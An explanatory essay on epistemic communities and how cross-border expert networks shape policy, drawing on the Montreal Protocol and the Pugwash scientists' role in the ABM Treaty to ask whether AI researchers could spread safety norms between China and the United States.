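# Networks of AI researchers across borders as a channel for safety norms

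## What is an epistemic community?

An epistemic community is a network of experts who agree on how a problem works and what counts as evidence about it, and who want policy to reflect what they know. Political scientists use the idea to explain how specialists with little power of their own can still affect what governments do. Well-known examples are the American scientists and strategists who argued for nuclear arms control during the Cold War, and the atmospheric scientists who warned that industrial chemicals were thinning the ozone layer. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI, may or may not form such a community. If they do, and if it crosses borders, it could spread shared expectations about safe AI development between countries whose governments distrust each other, especially China and the United States.

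### Haas's four parts

Most scholars start from a definition by the political scientist Peter Haas in *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. *Introduction* defines an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can claim with authority to know things that policymakers need. Members can come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they must have four things in common, all of which the ozone case illustrates.

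Members of an epistemic community share values, which give them a reason to act. The ozone scientists shared the ordinary belief that cheap refrigerants do not justify giving people skin cancer.

They also share causal beliefs, which in Haas's sense connect a possible policy to a result. One such belief is that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there, so cutting their production will protect the ozone layer. A minister who knew only that the layer was getting thinner would not know what to do about it.

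Members also share tests of validity, the standards by which they decide among themselves which claims to accept. They accept atmospheric measurements, for example, but not a manufacturer's assurances. Haas mentions atmospheric scientists employed by a company who stuck to their scientific conclusions even when these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs. A footnote describes a Catholic priest trained in carbon dating who offered evidence against the claim that the Turin shroud was Christ's.

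The last part is a common policy enterprise, a practical project to which members apply their professional skills because they think it will make people better off. Here the project was to get governments to restrict chlorofluorocarbons.

Experts can form an epistemic community and still be wrong. Haas was interested in the political influence of such communities, and wrote that they supply agreed knowledge, which is not necessarily true. *Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop, 2011), a review of two decades of research on the concept, cites an example from South African health policy, where an epistemic community faced a "counter-epistemic community" with a fundamentally different understanding of AIDS and radically different advice. Proof that AI researchers form an epistemic community would therefore not show that their warnings are sound.

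Solid proof that a group is an epistemic community is also rare. Dunlop counted 638 articles, chapters and books that cite Haas's essay, across 54 disciplines, and found that few of them identify a community by its four shared elements. Most use the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice. The names on a public letter are easy to collect, but finding out what the signatories believe about cause and effect takes interviews, surveys and a lot of reading. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) judged that AI researchers did have strong shared causal beliefs and common policy projects. The paper concentrated on laboratories in the United States and Europe, however, so it leaves open whether researchers elsewhere share them, which is harder to establish.

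Whether AI researchers form an epistemic community may be a matter of degree. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argues that these communities can be strong or weak, and hypothesizes that the more cohesive ones have more influence. If the hypothesis holds, a thin network of AI scientists who agree on a few dangers and little else could still count as an epistemic community, though not a very persuasive one.

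### Disciplines, interest groups and advocacy networks

Members of a scientific discipline share causal beliefs and tests of validity, but they lack the shared values and common policy enterprise of an epistemic community. Haas gives the example of economics. Economists as a whole are a profession, but the Keynesians among them can be an epistemic community because they have a view of what governments should do and work to bring it about. Machine learning as a whole is also a discipline, since two researchers can agree on what an experiment shows and disagree completely about whether anyone should build the system it could lead to.

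An interest group, such as a trade association, has a policy enterprise and members who want the same thing, but it lacks shared causal beliefs and shared tests of validity. It can use whatever argument helps its case. Haas expected the members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, but he did not expect this of an interest group.

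An advocacy network is a set of activists and organisations who campaign together across borders for a principle. Keck and Sikkink (1998) popularised the term in *Activists beyond Borders*. *From Santiago to Seattle*, Taylor Boas's (2000) report of a lecture by Sikkink, gives their definition: the members are "bound together by shared values, common discourse, and dense exchanges of information". The definition does not include shared causal beliefs or shared tests of validity, so an advocacy network lacks the same two parts as an interest group. It differs from a trade association because its members are united by principle rather than material interest. Advocacy networks use evidence, often very well, but the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage did not rest on a finding that new data could have overturned.

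The politics of whaling involved all of these groups except a discipline. Cetologists, the biologists who study whales, were the epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and environmentalists were a lobbying coalition.

Real cases are messier. Experts make alliances, and Dunlop doubts that anyone can influence politics while staying as far above it as Haas's picture suggests. Many AI researchers joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking to ban weapons that select and kill targets by themselves. These researchers were acting as part of an advocacy network, even if they also belonged to an epistemic community. Commercial interest is a further complication in AI, though it mostly wasn't in whale biology. As Belfield points out, almost everyone in AI is an employee, and much of the field works in large corporate laboratories.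 A researcher who calls for restraint may be asking it of their own employer or of their employer's competitors, and an outsider will have trouble telling expert judgement from commercial interest.

### Norms, and three kinds of safety norm

Such a network might spread norms. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition of a norm, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" distinguishes norms from behaviour that is merely regular. A norm is in force when people disapprove of those who break it and those who break it feel they owe an explanation.

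An investigator can look for a norm in the explanations people give for breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the United States, which insisted on keeping land mines in South Korea and went to some trouble to explain why. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate the existence of a norm from obedience to it. The same reasoning applies to AI safety norms, which are shared expectations about what developers or users should or should not do to prevent serious harm. If a company skips a safety test and then defends itself in public, its defense is decent evidence that a norm exists but poor evidence that the norm works.

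Norms are easy to confuse with principles, of which AI has many. In *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, Finnemore (2017) distinguishes the two by whether they specify who has to do what. "AI should be safe" is a principle because it sets a goal without specifying anyone's duties. "A company checks whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon before releasing it" would be a norm if the companies concerned expected it of one another. Finnemore notes that principles appeal politically partly because they are vague, so signatories can't be held to very much. Laws differ from norms in that the state can enforce them, though the two often go together, and many professional norms in computer security later became law.

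Announcing a norm does not create one. The American government condemned commercial cyber-espionage, the hacking of foreign firms for their trade secrets, but by Finnemore's account this alone produced no norm. One began to take shape only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 signed on. Scientists' consensus statements, which participants in a meeting sign jointly, are likewise proposals until the people they address accept them.

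For AI, it helps to sort safety norms into three kinds by who has to act.

Norms of research conduct govern what individual scientists study, what they publish and whom they work with. An example would be an expectation that nobody posts instructions for removing the safeguards from a widely used model.

Norms of building and testing apply to the organisations that develop AI. They matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These norms include testing for dangerous abilities before release and keeping a reliable way to shut a system down.

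Some norms concern what states should agree to, and these bind governments. An example would be a rule that no country lets an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Proposals at this level often take the form of red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours that developers must never build or permit. They also raise the problem of verification, meaning how one party can check that another is keeping an agreement. It is much harder for a government to see what is running in a rival's data centre than for scientists to see what a colleague has published.

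### Two routes: advising governments and holding colleagues to it

Researchers can spread a norm by advising governments, who then adopt it as policy or negotiate over it with each other. Haas had this route in mind, and it depends on officials who are unsure what to do and willing to listen. Belfield describes AI researchers taking it in the debate over autonomous weapons. They talked privately with diplomats at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum that had negotiated over landmines and blinding lasers, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 open letter. By 2020 this had helped to put the weapons on the international agenda but had not produced a ban.

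The other route is through the profession, where researchers hold their colleagues to the norm whatever governments do. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that professional training passes on values along with techniques. Medical schools teach doctors to put life first, and armies teach soldiers to give up life for certain goals. Where training has not instilled the norm, colleagues can apply pressure. In April 2018, Belfield reports, 50 researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on such weapons. This was about as favourable a case as possible, because the boycott targeted a single university that needed foreign partners and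 had to give up little to make the promise. A weapons laboratory with secret funding would have had much less to lose from a boycott.

Each route suits some norms better than others. Researchers can maintain norms of research conduct almost entirely within the profession, but only governments can make agreements between states. Norms for building and testing systems can take either route, since a legislature can require a safety test and engineers can refuse to release a system without one.

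### Track II and Track 1.5

Rival governments do not always want to talk officially, or cannot say much when they do. Track II dialogue consists of unofficial policy talks between private experts from rival countries, whereas Track I is ordinary diplomacy. In Track 1.5 talks, some officials also take part, usually without speaking for their governments. Nobody at these meetings can commit a state to anything, which is a weakness but also lets participants try out ideas that a diplomat could not yet raise.

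Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this sort of diplomacy may work slowly and indirectly, as people who meet often and work together on technical tasks become predictable to one another, then trust one another, and in time may come to see things alike. Sikkink's research on advocacy networks fits with this. According to Boas's report of a lecture, Sikkink had yet to find a network that began solely over the internet; trust came first, often from meeting in person, and email kept the networks going afterwards.

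A dialogue is not an epistemic community, since two delegations can meet every year for a decade and have nothing else in common. Haas named a better sign of a community that crosses borders, which is that people in different countries collaborate on a common policy agenda even though no material interest ties them together. Joint research that materially benefits both sides is therefore weak evidence of such a community.

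### Why China and the West are the hard case

The companies and institutes that build the most capable AI systems are concentrated in the United States and China, whose governments are strategic rivals. Norms are easier to establish in a small, like-minded group, as Finnemore says of cyberspace, but this risks creating separate silos of competing norms. A safety norm that held only among Western laboratories would be one such silo.

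Does everyone have to join? Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and they observe that the norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to sign the treaty. But a land-mine ban saves limbs wherever countries observe it. With frontier AI, if the fear is a system that could do harm worldwide, one capable developer that ignores the norm may be enough to defeat it. China and the United States are both critical states on that view. The espionage case gives some reason for hope here, since it began with a bilateral agreement between these same two governments in 2015, and the G20 followed. (Signing on is not the same as stopping, as anyone in computer security will say.)

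Rivalry can also affect the experts themselves. Cross cites an objection from the political scientist Ronald Krebs that members of an epistemic community may simply be reflecting their own country's culture and strategic interests. Dunlop provides some evidence for this, citing a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union. It found that national context and left-right political views affected the policies they preferred, even though the scientists came from mostly allied countries.

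## How can experts change what a government wants?

Officials may not know where their country's interest lies on a technical problem. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992), the essay that supplied the definition of an epistemic community, starts from this uncertainty, whereas many theories of world politics assume that governments already know what they want and focus on which of them has the power to get it. A minister may want to protect both jobs and public health, for example, without knowing whether the propellant in a spray can threatens either. Whoever answers that question helps decide what the minister will want.

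### Uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation

Haas's mechanism begins when officials are uncertain because they lack facts about the situation or the general knowledge to predict where each course of action leads. Haas took from the social theorist Jon Elster the point that people in this position can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Raw measurements and guesses about a rival's intentions don't help them much. They need someone to explain how the process works and what would follow from interfering with it.

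Uncertainty also disrupts ordinary politics, because leaders who can't tell who will gain or lose from a policy struggle to work out who their allies are or which choice will keep them in office. Their ministries' usual routines may not fit the problem either. Even so, leaders may not ask for advice. Haas thought officials often don't notice how little they understand until there is a crisis, and that scientists sometimes cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the newspapers.

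The experts then explain the problem's causes and effects, rule out policies that would not work, and point to side effects on other issues. Officials may conclude from this that their country has an interest they had not recognised. They still make the decision, but they choose from a list of policies that the experts have shortened.

Institutionalisation is the step where the experts' view becomes part of how a government works. Experts take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, or they write the rules. Officials who arrive later follow those rules without anyone having to persuade them. Haas used this process to explain why cooperation between states sometimes outlasts the balance of power that first made it possible.

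All of this can happen inside a single government. *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) described how an idea spreads among several governments as a kind of evolution with four stages. In the innovation stage, experts develop a new account of a problem and a policy to go with it. In the diffusion stage, they pass it to colleagues and officials in other countries. Selection is the political stage, when governments adopt some ideas and drop others. The last stage is persistence, which depends mainly on institutions that the experts helped to create. An idea can fail at any stage, and presumably most do.

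### The ozone scientists and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty of 1987 went through every stage. *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) reconstructs the treaty's history from more than thirty-five interviews and the files of the State Department and the UN's environment programme.

The innovation was a new interpretation of a known fact, the presence of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the atmosphere. The British scientist James Lovelock had built an instrument sensitive enough to detect them, and assumed that they were inert and harmless. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere and that the chlorine destroys ozone. Their argument got little publicity until they presented it to the American Chemical Society that September.

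Officials could hardly check the ozone science for themselves. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, and most models included about 150 of these or fewer when projecting ozone levels a century ahead. The projections were also very sensitive to assumptions. If emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent, the projected damage to public health was 90 percent higher.

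Support for limiting CFCs spread slowly and unevenly. The United States banned them as a spray propellant in 1978, while the European Community adopted weaker limits in 1980. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica, which created the crisis that Haas's mechanism requires. In 1986 NASA and several partners published a three-volume assessment through the World Meteorological Organization, which gave negotiators from different countries a common scientific text.

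By the selection stage, some of the experts were very close to the decision. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the network as Haas saw it, lists Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, alongside Rowland, Molina and the NASA physicist Robert Watson. This explains the scientists' access, but if the negotiator belongs to the community, a finding that the community influenced him is partly true by definition.

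The State Department set out its principles for a treaty in November 1986. In 1987 a UN scientific meeting compared what different models projected under different controls, so that delegates could see what each proposal would do to the ozone layer. Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol that September. It froze the production and consumption of five CFCs at their 1986 levels and then cut them in steps to half of those levels by 1999. Developing countries got ten extra years. Scientists had made the case for cutting CFCs, but the 50 percent figure was a compromise between the American delegation, which had wanted something close to a complete phase-out, and the European Community, which had wanted much less.

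Scientists kept influencing governments after the Montreal Protocol was signed because it required governments to review its controls from 1990 onwards in the light of new evidence. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) describes major changes in scientific understanding after the treaty, including on the Antarctic ozone losses. Governments had agreed to halve CFCs before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. In October 1987, a month after the signing, the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely to blame. In June 1990, 93 countries agreed to ban CFCs altogether.

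### What industry and national interest explain

Haas argued that the scientists changed the behavior of the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, and so changed the situation facing every other government and company.

In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) gives the companies a larger part. DuPont broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 by supporting an international limit on the growth of CFC emissions. It had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and restarted that research in 1986. Many observers suspected it wanted a treaty that would create a market for its new products. The negotiating governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves, so they learned what was technically feasible from the companies that stood to profit. Falkner calls the companies' advantage "technological power".

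The timing partly supports Haas. DuPont had worked on substitutes in the 1970s and still opposed regulation for years afterwards, so the prospect of selling them can't fully explain why it changed its position in 1986. Falkner also links the industry's shift to the growing scientific evidence.

Commercial interests explain more of what governments wanted after 1987. Some of the CFC substitutes, known as HCFCs, still did some damage to ozone, whereas HFCs contained no chlorine and seemed to do none. The British firm ICI moved quickly into HFCs, while DuPont and the French firm Atochem also expanded their production of HCFCs. By the early 1990s, European governments except France were campaigning for an early end to HCFCs. The atmospheric science was the same for all of them, so the companies' product lines are a better explanation for the split.

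National interest also slowed the treaty. Britain could block a common European position because the full committee of environment ministers worked by consensus. A British review group of ozone scientists reported in 1987 and 1988. In March 1989, all twelve members of the European Community, including Britain, agreed to ban the chemicals. This sequence fits Haas's mechanism, though by then British industry also had substitutes to sell.

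### When to expect influence

Cross collected the conditions that researchers have proposed since 1992 for experts to influence governments. The most commonly proposed is uncertainty. Experts also have more influence when they agree with one another, when they can reach the people who decide, and when a crisis or a failed policy has left officials dissatisfied with their current approach.

Cholera shows why agreement among experts matters. For much of the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease. They reached a consensus only in the 1890s, and governments could then adopt international sanitary rules for the first time.

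According to the same list, experts influence governments more easily early in a debate, before officials have worked out what change would cost. It also helps if the problem concerns nature rather than society, if the evidence consists of respected numbers rather than subjective judgements, and if the proposals fit existing institutions. The ozone scientists met nearly all of these conditions.

Experts can fail to change what a government wants. Haas noted that officials can use uncertain forecasts to justify waiting and leaving the problem to somebody else. Shared knowledge also leads to shared policy only if it gives governments a reason to act together, and experts can agree that cooperation is pointless. In negotiations over international commodity prices, a consensus emerged that governments would not gain jointly from cooperating, and the effort collapsed.

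### Three objections and their replies

Researchers have mostly studied cases in which the experts won. Dunlop describes Haas's cases as extreme examples that show the most influence experts can have. Anthony Zito, who studied European policy on acid rain, admitted that he deliberately chose an easy test. Haas also acknowledged that earlier research on scientists in American government had found only slight and temporary effects.

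Climate change is the obvious failure to compare with ozone. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, a history of how climate change reached governments, describes scientists who did much the same things as their ozone colleagues. In 1985, 89 participants from 29 countries met at Villach in Austria, confirmed that the planet was warming and pressed for political action. A conference in Toronto in 1988 called on rich countries to cut their emissions by 20 percent by 2005. Governments responded that year by setting up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and they elect its chair themselves. Haas saw the panel as an attempt to regain control of scientists who had pushed the issue up the agenda too fast.

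Haas doubted that experts could bring about a climate agreement because the United States was reluctant, action would be costly, and the cost would fall unevenly on different countries. These are sensible reasons, but they concern interests and power rather than the quality of the advice. They also suggest that the ozone scientists succeeded partly because what they asked for was cheap.

Dunlop argues that researchers should lower their expectations and ask what officials learned, rather than whether those officials signed a treaty. This seems fair, because experts are rarely active when decisions are made. But it also makes influence much easier to claim, since an official can learn a great deal from a scientist and then not act on it.

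Another objection is that governments pick the experts who suit them. Dunlop calls some epistemic communities "governmental", meaning that officials selected the members to justify a decision they had already made. In the 1980s, for example, European leaders who already wanted a monetary union appointed the Delors Committee to work out how to get one. Dunlop also studied the dispute over growth hormones for farm animals. Experts in Europe and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side used its own experts to justify its policy.

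Haas replied that experts whom officials recruit for political reasons sometimes steer policy towards goals the officials never had in mind. Dunlop found some movement of this kind in the hormone case, where European officials at first used their experts in a calculating way but later absorbed more of their outlook. Cross adds that it doesn't matter who convened a group if its members later develop their own aims and standards. All of this is plausible, but each case needs proof. The best evidence would be an occasion when the advisers told their patrons something unwelcome and got their way.

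The objection from power is harder to answer, and Haas's own volume contains an example. G. John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War. Haas called this a limiting case because experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. He concluded more broadly that expert networks influence the form of a policy, while the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments follow their advice.

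Scholars disagree about what Ikenberry's case shows. Cross cites it as a case of economists persuading governments, while Dunlop cites it as a case of governments assembling the economists to help them change direction. Since three specialists read this well-documented episode in three ways, claims of influence over recent and partly secret decisions deserve a good deal of caution.

Ronald Krebs argued, as Cross reports it, that leaders may rely on experts for seemingly technical matters, such as the effects of pollution, but seldom for the basic questions of international politics. Cross replies that experts often work inside government and help to make both kinds of policy. Adler and Haas largely concede that power matters, since they accept that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices the experts helped to create. If Krebs is right, governments may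 rely on AI researchers to work out how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but seldom to decide whether to hold back a technology that a rival is also building, which is one of the most basic kinds of question between states.

### Cross's answer: look inside the group

Cross accepted that politics determines how high the barriers to expert influence are, and asked why some groups overcome them and others don't. Cross thought the usual answer, uncertainty, was inadequate. Governments are uncertain about most things most of the time, so uncertainty can't explain why experts succeed in one case and fail in another. Cross argued that uncertainty gives experts a chance to advise officials but doesn't make officials more likely to follow their advice.

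Cross's explanation was cohesion, which an investigator can judge by four things:

- how selective the profession is and how similar its members' training has been
- how often they meet, and whether they meet informally and in small groups
- whether they share professional norms about how to argue and reach agreement
- whether they have a common culture, in the sense that they identify with one another

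A group of experts doesn't need every kind of tie between its members to be strong. If the ties are strong overall, the group can stay together even when members disagree about substance.

The best examples come from Brussels, where ambassadors to the European Union work under instructions from their capitals but often try to persuade their governments to accept a common position. Senior military officers on one EU committee go further. If instructions from a capital would break an existing consensus, the officer may skip the meeting and send a deputy to read them out.

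These examples show cohesion clearly, but they come from an unusually favourable setting, where officials meet constantly and represent governments that have already agreed to integrate. Cohesion might therefore be as much a result of political agreement as a cause of it. There is also evidence that a group can succeed with less cohesion. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes the American nuclear arms-control community as a collection of factions with some common ground and common opponents. Cross offered the idea that cohesion matters as a hypothesis for future research to test, and it should be treated as one.

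### Telling influence from coincidence

Haas called the research methods for showing experts' influence straightforward but painstaking. An investigator first establishes which experts belonged to the group and what they believed, then traces what they did, asks what officials would have done without them, and considers other explanations. Haas also wanted investigators to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the period before the experts became involved with the period after.

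These instructions translate into five observations, and the ozone case shows what each looks like.

1. The experts held the view before the officials did, and dated documents prove it. Molina and Rowland published in 1974, four years before the American ban on CFC propellants.

2. Somebody can trace the route by which the view reached the decision, through a named adviser, a briefing, a draft or a post. In the ozone case, scientists and diplomats worked together on the American side.

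3. The policy contains the experts' reasoning as well as their conclusion. The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by its power to deplete ozone, a measure that came from atmospheric science. A general promise to protect the environment would have proved much less.

4. Someone with the power to decide changed position, or gave up an option they would otherwise have taken. DuPont did so in 1986 and Britain by 1989.

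5. Rival explanations fit the facts less well, and governments or companies that had less contact with the experts did not move, or moved later. This is where the ozone case is weakest, because by 1986 the science and DuPont's commercial interest both pointed towards a treaty.

The same observations can show whether experts have influenced a company or a laboratory. They also help in judging weaker evidence. An attendance list shows only that people met, and a joint statement shows what its signatories were willing to endorse on a particular date. Suppose a government adopts a rule on AI a month after an unofficial dialogue recommended it. That would count as the first observation only if officials had not already been drafting the rule. The case for influence would be much stronger if a participant had written the text and the ministry had been planning something different.

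## What did the nuclear arms-control scientists achieve?

In July 1957 twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss how to prevent a nuclear war. None of them could commit a government to anything. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against nuclear missiles, and historians of the Pugwash meetings often give the meetings part of the credit. This is probably the best-known case of scientists from rival countries changing their governments' policies, though the evidence is much better for some parts of this account than for others.

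### From Pugwash to the Doty group

The meeting grew out of a manifesto that Albert Einstein endorsed just before his death and the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London in July 1955. It called on scientists to hold a conference on the danger of nuclear war. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first one. According to Kraft and Sachse (2020) in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a five-member committee that included one Soviet physicist then took charge. It decided whom to invite and forbade delegates to reveal who had said what. It also left plenty of time for informal talk at picnics, at cocktail parties and on walks. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

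Kraft and Sachse call it a useful myth that scientists share a common language and can put national loyalties aside for a discussion, as the organisers liked to say. In practice, delegates constantly postured along Cold War lines. Western organisers such as Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American bomb project in 1944, were outsiders whom their governments distrusted. The Soviet state, by contrast, picked its delegates for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. This limited what they could say, but it also meant that what they heard had a good chance of reaching the Kremlin.

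At the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow, participants proposed a smaller US-Soviet study group. It became known as the Doty group, after Paul Doty, the Harvard biochemist who led the American side from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, credits Pugwash and the Doty group jointly with a radical change in the Soviet position on missile defence, but concludes that the scientists needed smaller and more effective meetings than the conferences to have a political effect. This conclusion fits Cross's hypothesis about cohesion.

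### Why a missile defence can make both sides less safe

The Americans came to these meetings arguing that a country can endanger itself by building a missile shield. This is counterintuitive, so the example below illustrates it with invented numbers.

Country A believes it can deter an attack by Country B if 200 of its warheads would reach B in retaliation. While B has no defence, A needs 200 warheads. B then builds 300 interceptors, each of which can engage one warhead and has a 0.7 probability of stopping it. On average they stop 0.7 × 300 = 210 warheads, so A now needs 200 + 210 = 410.

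B bought only defensive weapons, and A more than doubled its offensive ones. A can cancel each new interceptor with 0.7 of a warhead, so B gains only if an interceptor costs less than 70 percent as much as a warhead. A also has to guess how well the interceptors work, and a cautious planner will guess high. If A builds its 410 warheads and only one interceptor in five turns out to stop a warhead, the interceptors stop 60 in a full attack and 350 arrive. B has then paid for a defence and would suffer far more damage than if it had never built one.

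The effect in a crisis is worse. Suppose B strikes first and destroys 300 of A's 410 warheads on the ground, leaving 110. If B had no defence, all 110 would arrive, which should be enough to make B reconsider attacking. If B fires one interceptor at each surviving warhead, only about 33 arrive (110 × 0.3). If B could also fire its remaining 190 interceptors at the same warheads, and each shot succeeded or failed independently, about five would arrive.

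So a defence that would let many missiles through in a full attack can work well against the missiles left after a first strike. In a crisis, even if neither government wants a war, B might decide that it could survive one if it shot first. A can work this out too, which gives it a reason to fire before it loses its missiles.

The American scientists' argument against missile defences depends on both sides wanting nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. A government that planned to win a nuclear war by striking first would want missile defences for the same reason that the scientists feared them. In the early 1960s, Soviet military planners still considered it very important to strike before an American attack. The American scientists were therefore asking their Soviet colleagues to accept not only a limit on interceptors but also a theory of what nuclear weapons are for.

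### A national community came first

Arms-control theory was American, and according to Adler, so was the epistemic community behind it. He found that this community developed the idea at home and exported it later, although Haas's concept makes it natural to look for a network that spans countries from the beginning.

Its members were physicists, many of whom had worked in wartime laboratories, along with economists and mathematicians from places like the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. Around 1960 several of them attended a joint Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists among the participants Doty, the economist Thomas Schelling, the future secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner had come to the subject as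 staff director of a government study of how to defend the country, during which he became convinced that no defence could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war.

These experts had rivals among American strategists who thought that a country could fight and win a nuclear war, and who wanted to target the enemy's forces and defend against its missiles. The dispute could not be resolved by physics alone, and the American government settled it by basing its negotiations with Moscow on the arms controllers' ideas. Adler concludes that the arms controllers helped work out the American bargaining position on missile defence, proposed rules and methods of verification, and were instrumental in passing arms-control ideas to the Soviet Union.

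In this account, Pugwash was what Adler called a "switchboard". Its conferences connected people who would otherwise hardly have met, though neither the idea nor the community originated there. A cross-border community of AI researchers could likewise begin in one country, as long as its members had someone abroad to talk to.

### From American scientists to the treaty

The usual claim that scientists helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty involves four steps: American scientists had the argument first, they persuaded Soviet scientists, the Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders, and those leaders signed the treaty because of the argument.

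The evidence for the first link is strong. In 1964 American scientists told their Soviet counterparts that missile defences would not stop a determined adversary and would stimulate an arms race, and they proposed a treaty to limit them, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel's 1989 article about such contacts, *Arms Control Physics*. Three years later President Johnson decided to deploy a missile defence against the advice of his own science advisers, so the scientists held the view before their government did.

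There is also fairly good evidence that they persuaded Soviet scientists. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the fullest study of the Soviet side, describes how the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who met him before and after credited the meetings, though they were not neutral witnesses, since they belonged to the side doing the persuading. Some other Soviet critics of missile defence reached their view without Pugwash, by reading American publications and thinking for themselves. But Kubbig describes the American approach as quite alien to the Soviets beforehand, and it is hard to see where else senior Soviet scientists could have debated it with its proponents.

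On the third link, there is good evidence that the scientists had access to the Soviet leadership, but little evidence that they persuaded it. Von Hippel names two people who helped to persuade the Soviet government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the country's nuclear fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Both were close enough to the leadership to do so. The authorities were also paying attention. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and the leadership heard about this. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Doty group that December. However, hardly any record has come to light of a scientist making the case to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader.

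The most useful document is a report that Millionshchikov drafted for the Academy in September 1972, shortly before his death, and that Evangelista found in the Academy's archive. It lists six agreements that Millionshchikov thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty, the partial ban on nuclear tests and the Biological Weapons Convention. The report is valuable because it is Soviet, early and not addressed to a Western audience. But Millionshchikov had led the Soviet side of these talks and was reporting on their worth to his own institution. Six agreements in fifteen years also seems too many to credit to a series of conferences. Elsewhere in the report, he claims only that governments examined several of the proposals and used them in working out agreements.

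The last link, from Pugwash to the Soviet leaders' decision, is the weakest. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, and rejected limits on defences. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty. But the leaders did not need Pugwash to hear the stability argument, because Johnson and his defence secretary had made it to Kosygin in person, and American officials went on making it in the arms talks that followed. The leaders also wanted an agreement that would improve relations with Washington. And they may have concluded that missile defence did not work, in which case they would lose almost nothing by giving it up.

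Evangelista argues that none of these motives was enough, partly because some people in Moscow still believed in the technology. That is plausible, but the surviving record is inconclusive. Soviet negotiators did use the language of strategic stability, but they could have done so either because the scientists had convinced their leaders or because they wanted a deal and knew which arguments the Americans liked.

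On the American side, suburban homeowners helped the scientists. Von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, describes how the Pentagon planned to base interceptors on the outskirts of big cities. Each carried a nuclear warhead some 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and nearby residents objected. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, two senior government science advisers, then explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could fool the system with decoys. This gave a technical case to members of Congress who had started to worry about their voters. The Nixon administration moved the sites away from the cities, but still needed the vice-president's casting vote to get the system's funding through the Senate. It then decided to bargain the system away.

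The 1972 treaty let each country keep two interceptor sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site with 100 interceptors. That was too few to matter much against arsenals that were growing towards 10,000 long-range warheads each. The arsenals kept growing despite the treaty. Both sides had developed missiles that carry several warheads, partly because they expected defences that the treaty then ruled out. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

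I think the scientists made the treaty somewhat more likely and gave both governments a shared way to explain why they wanted it.

### Evangelista's paradox

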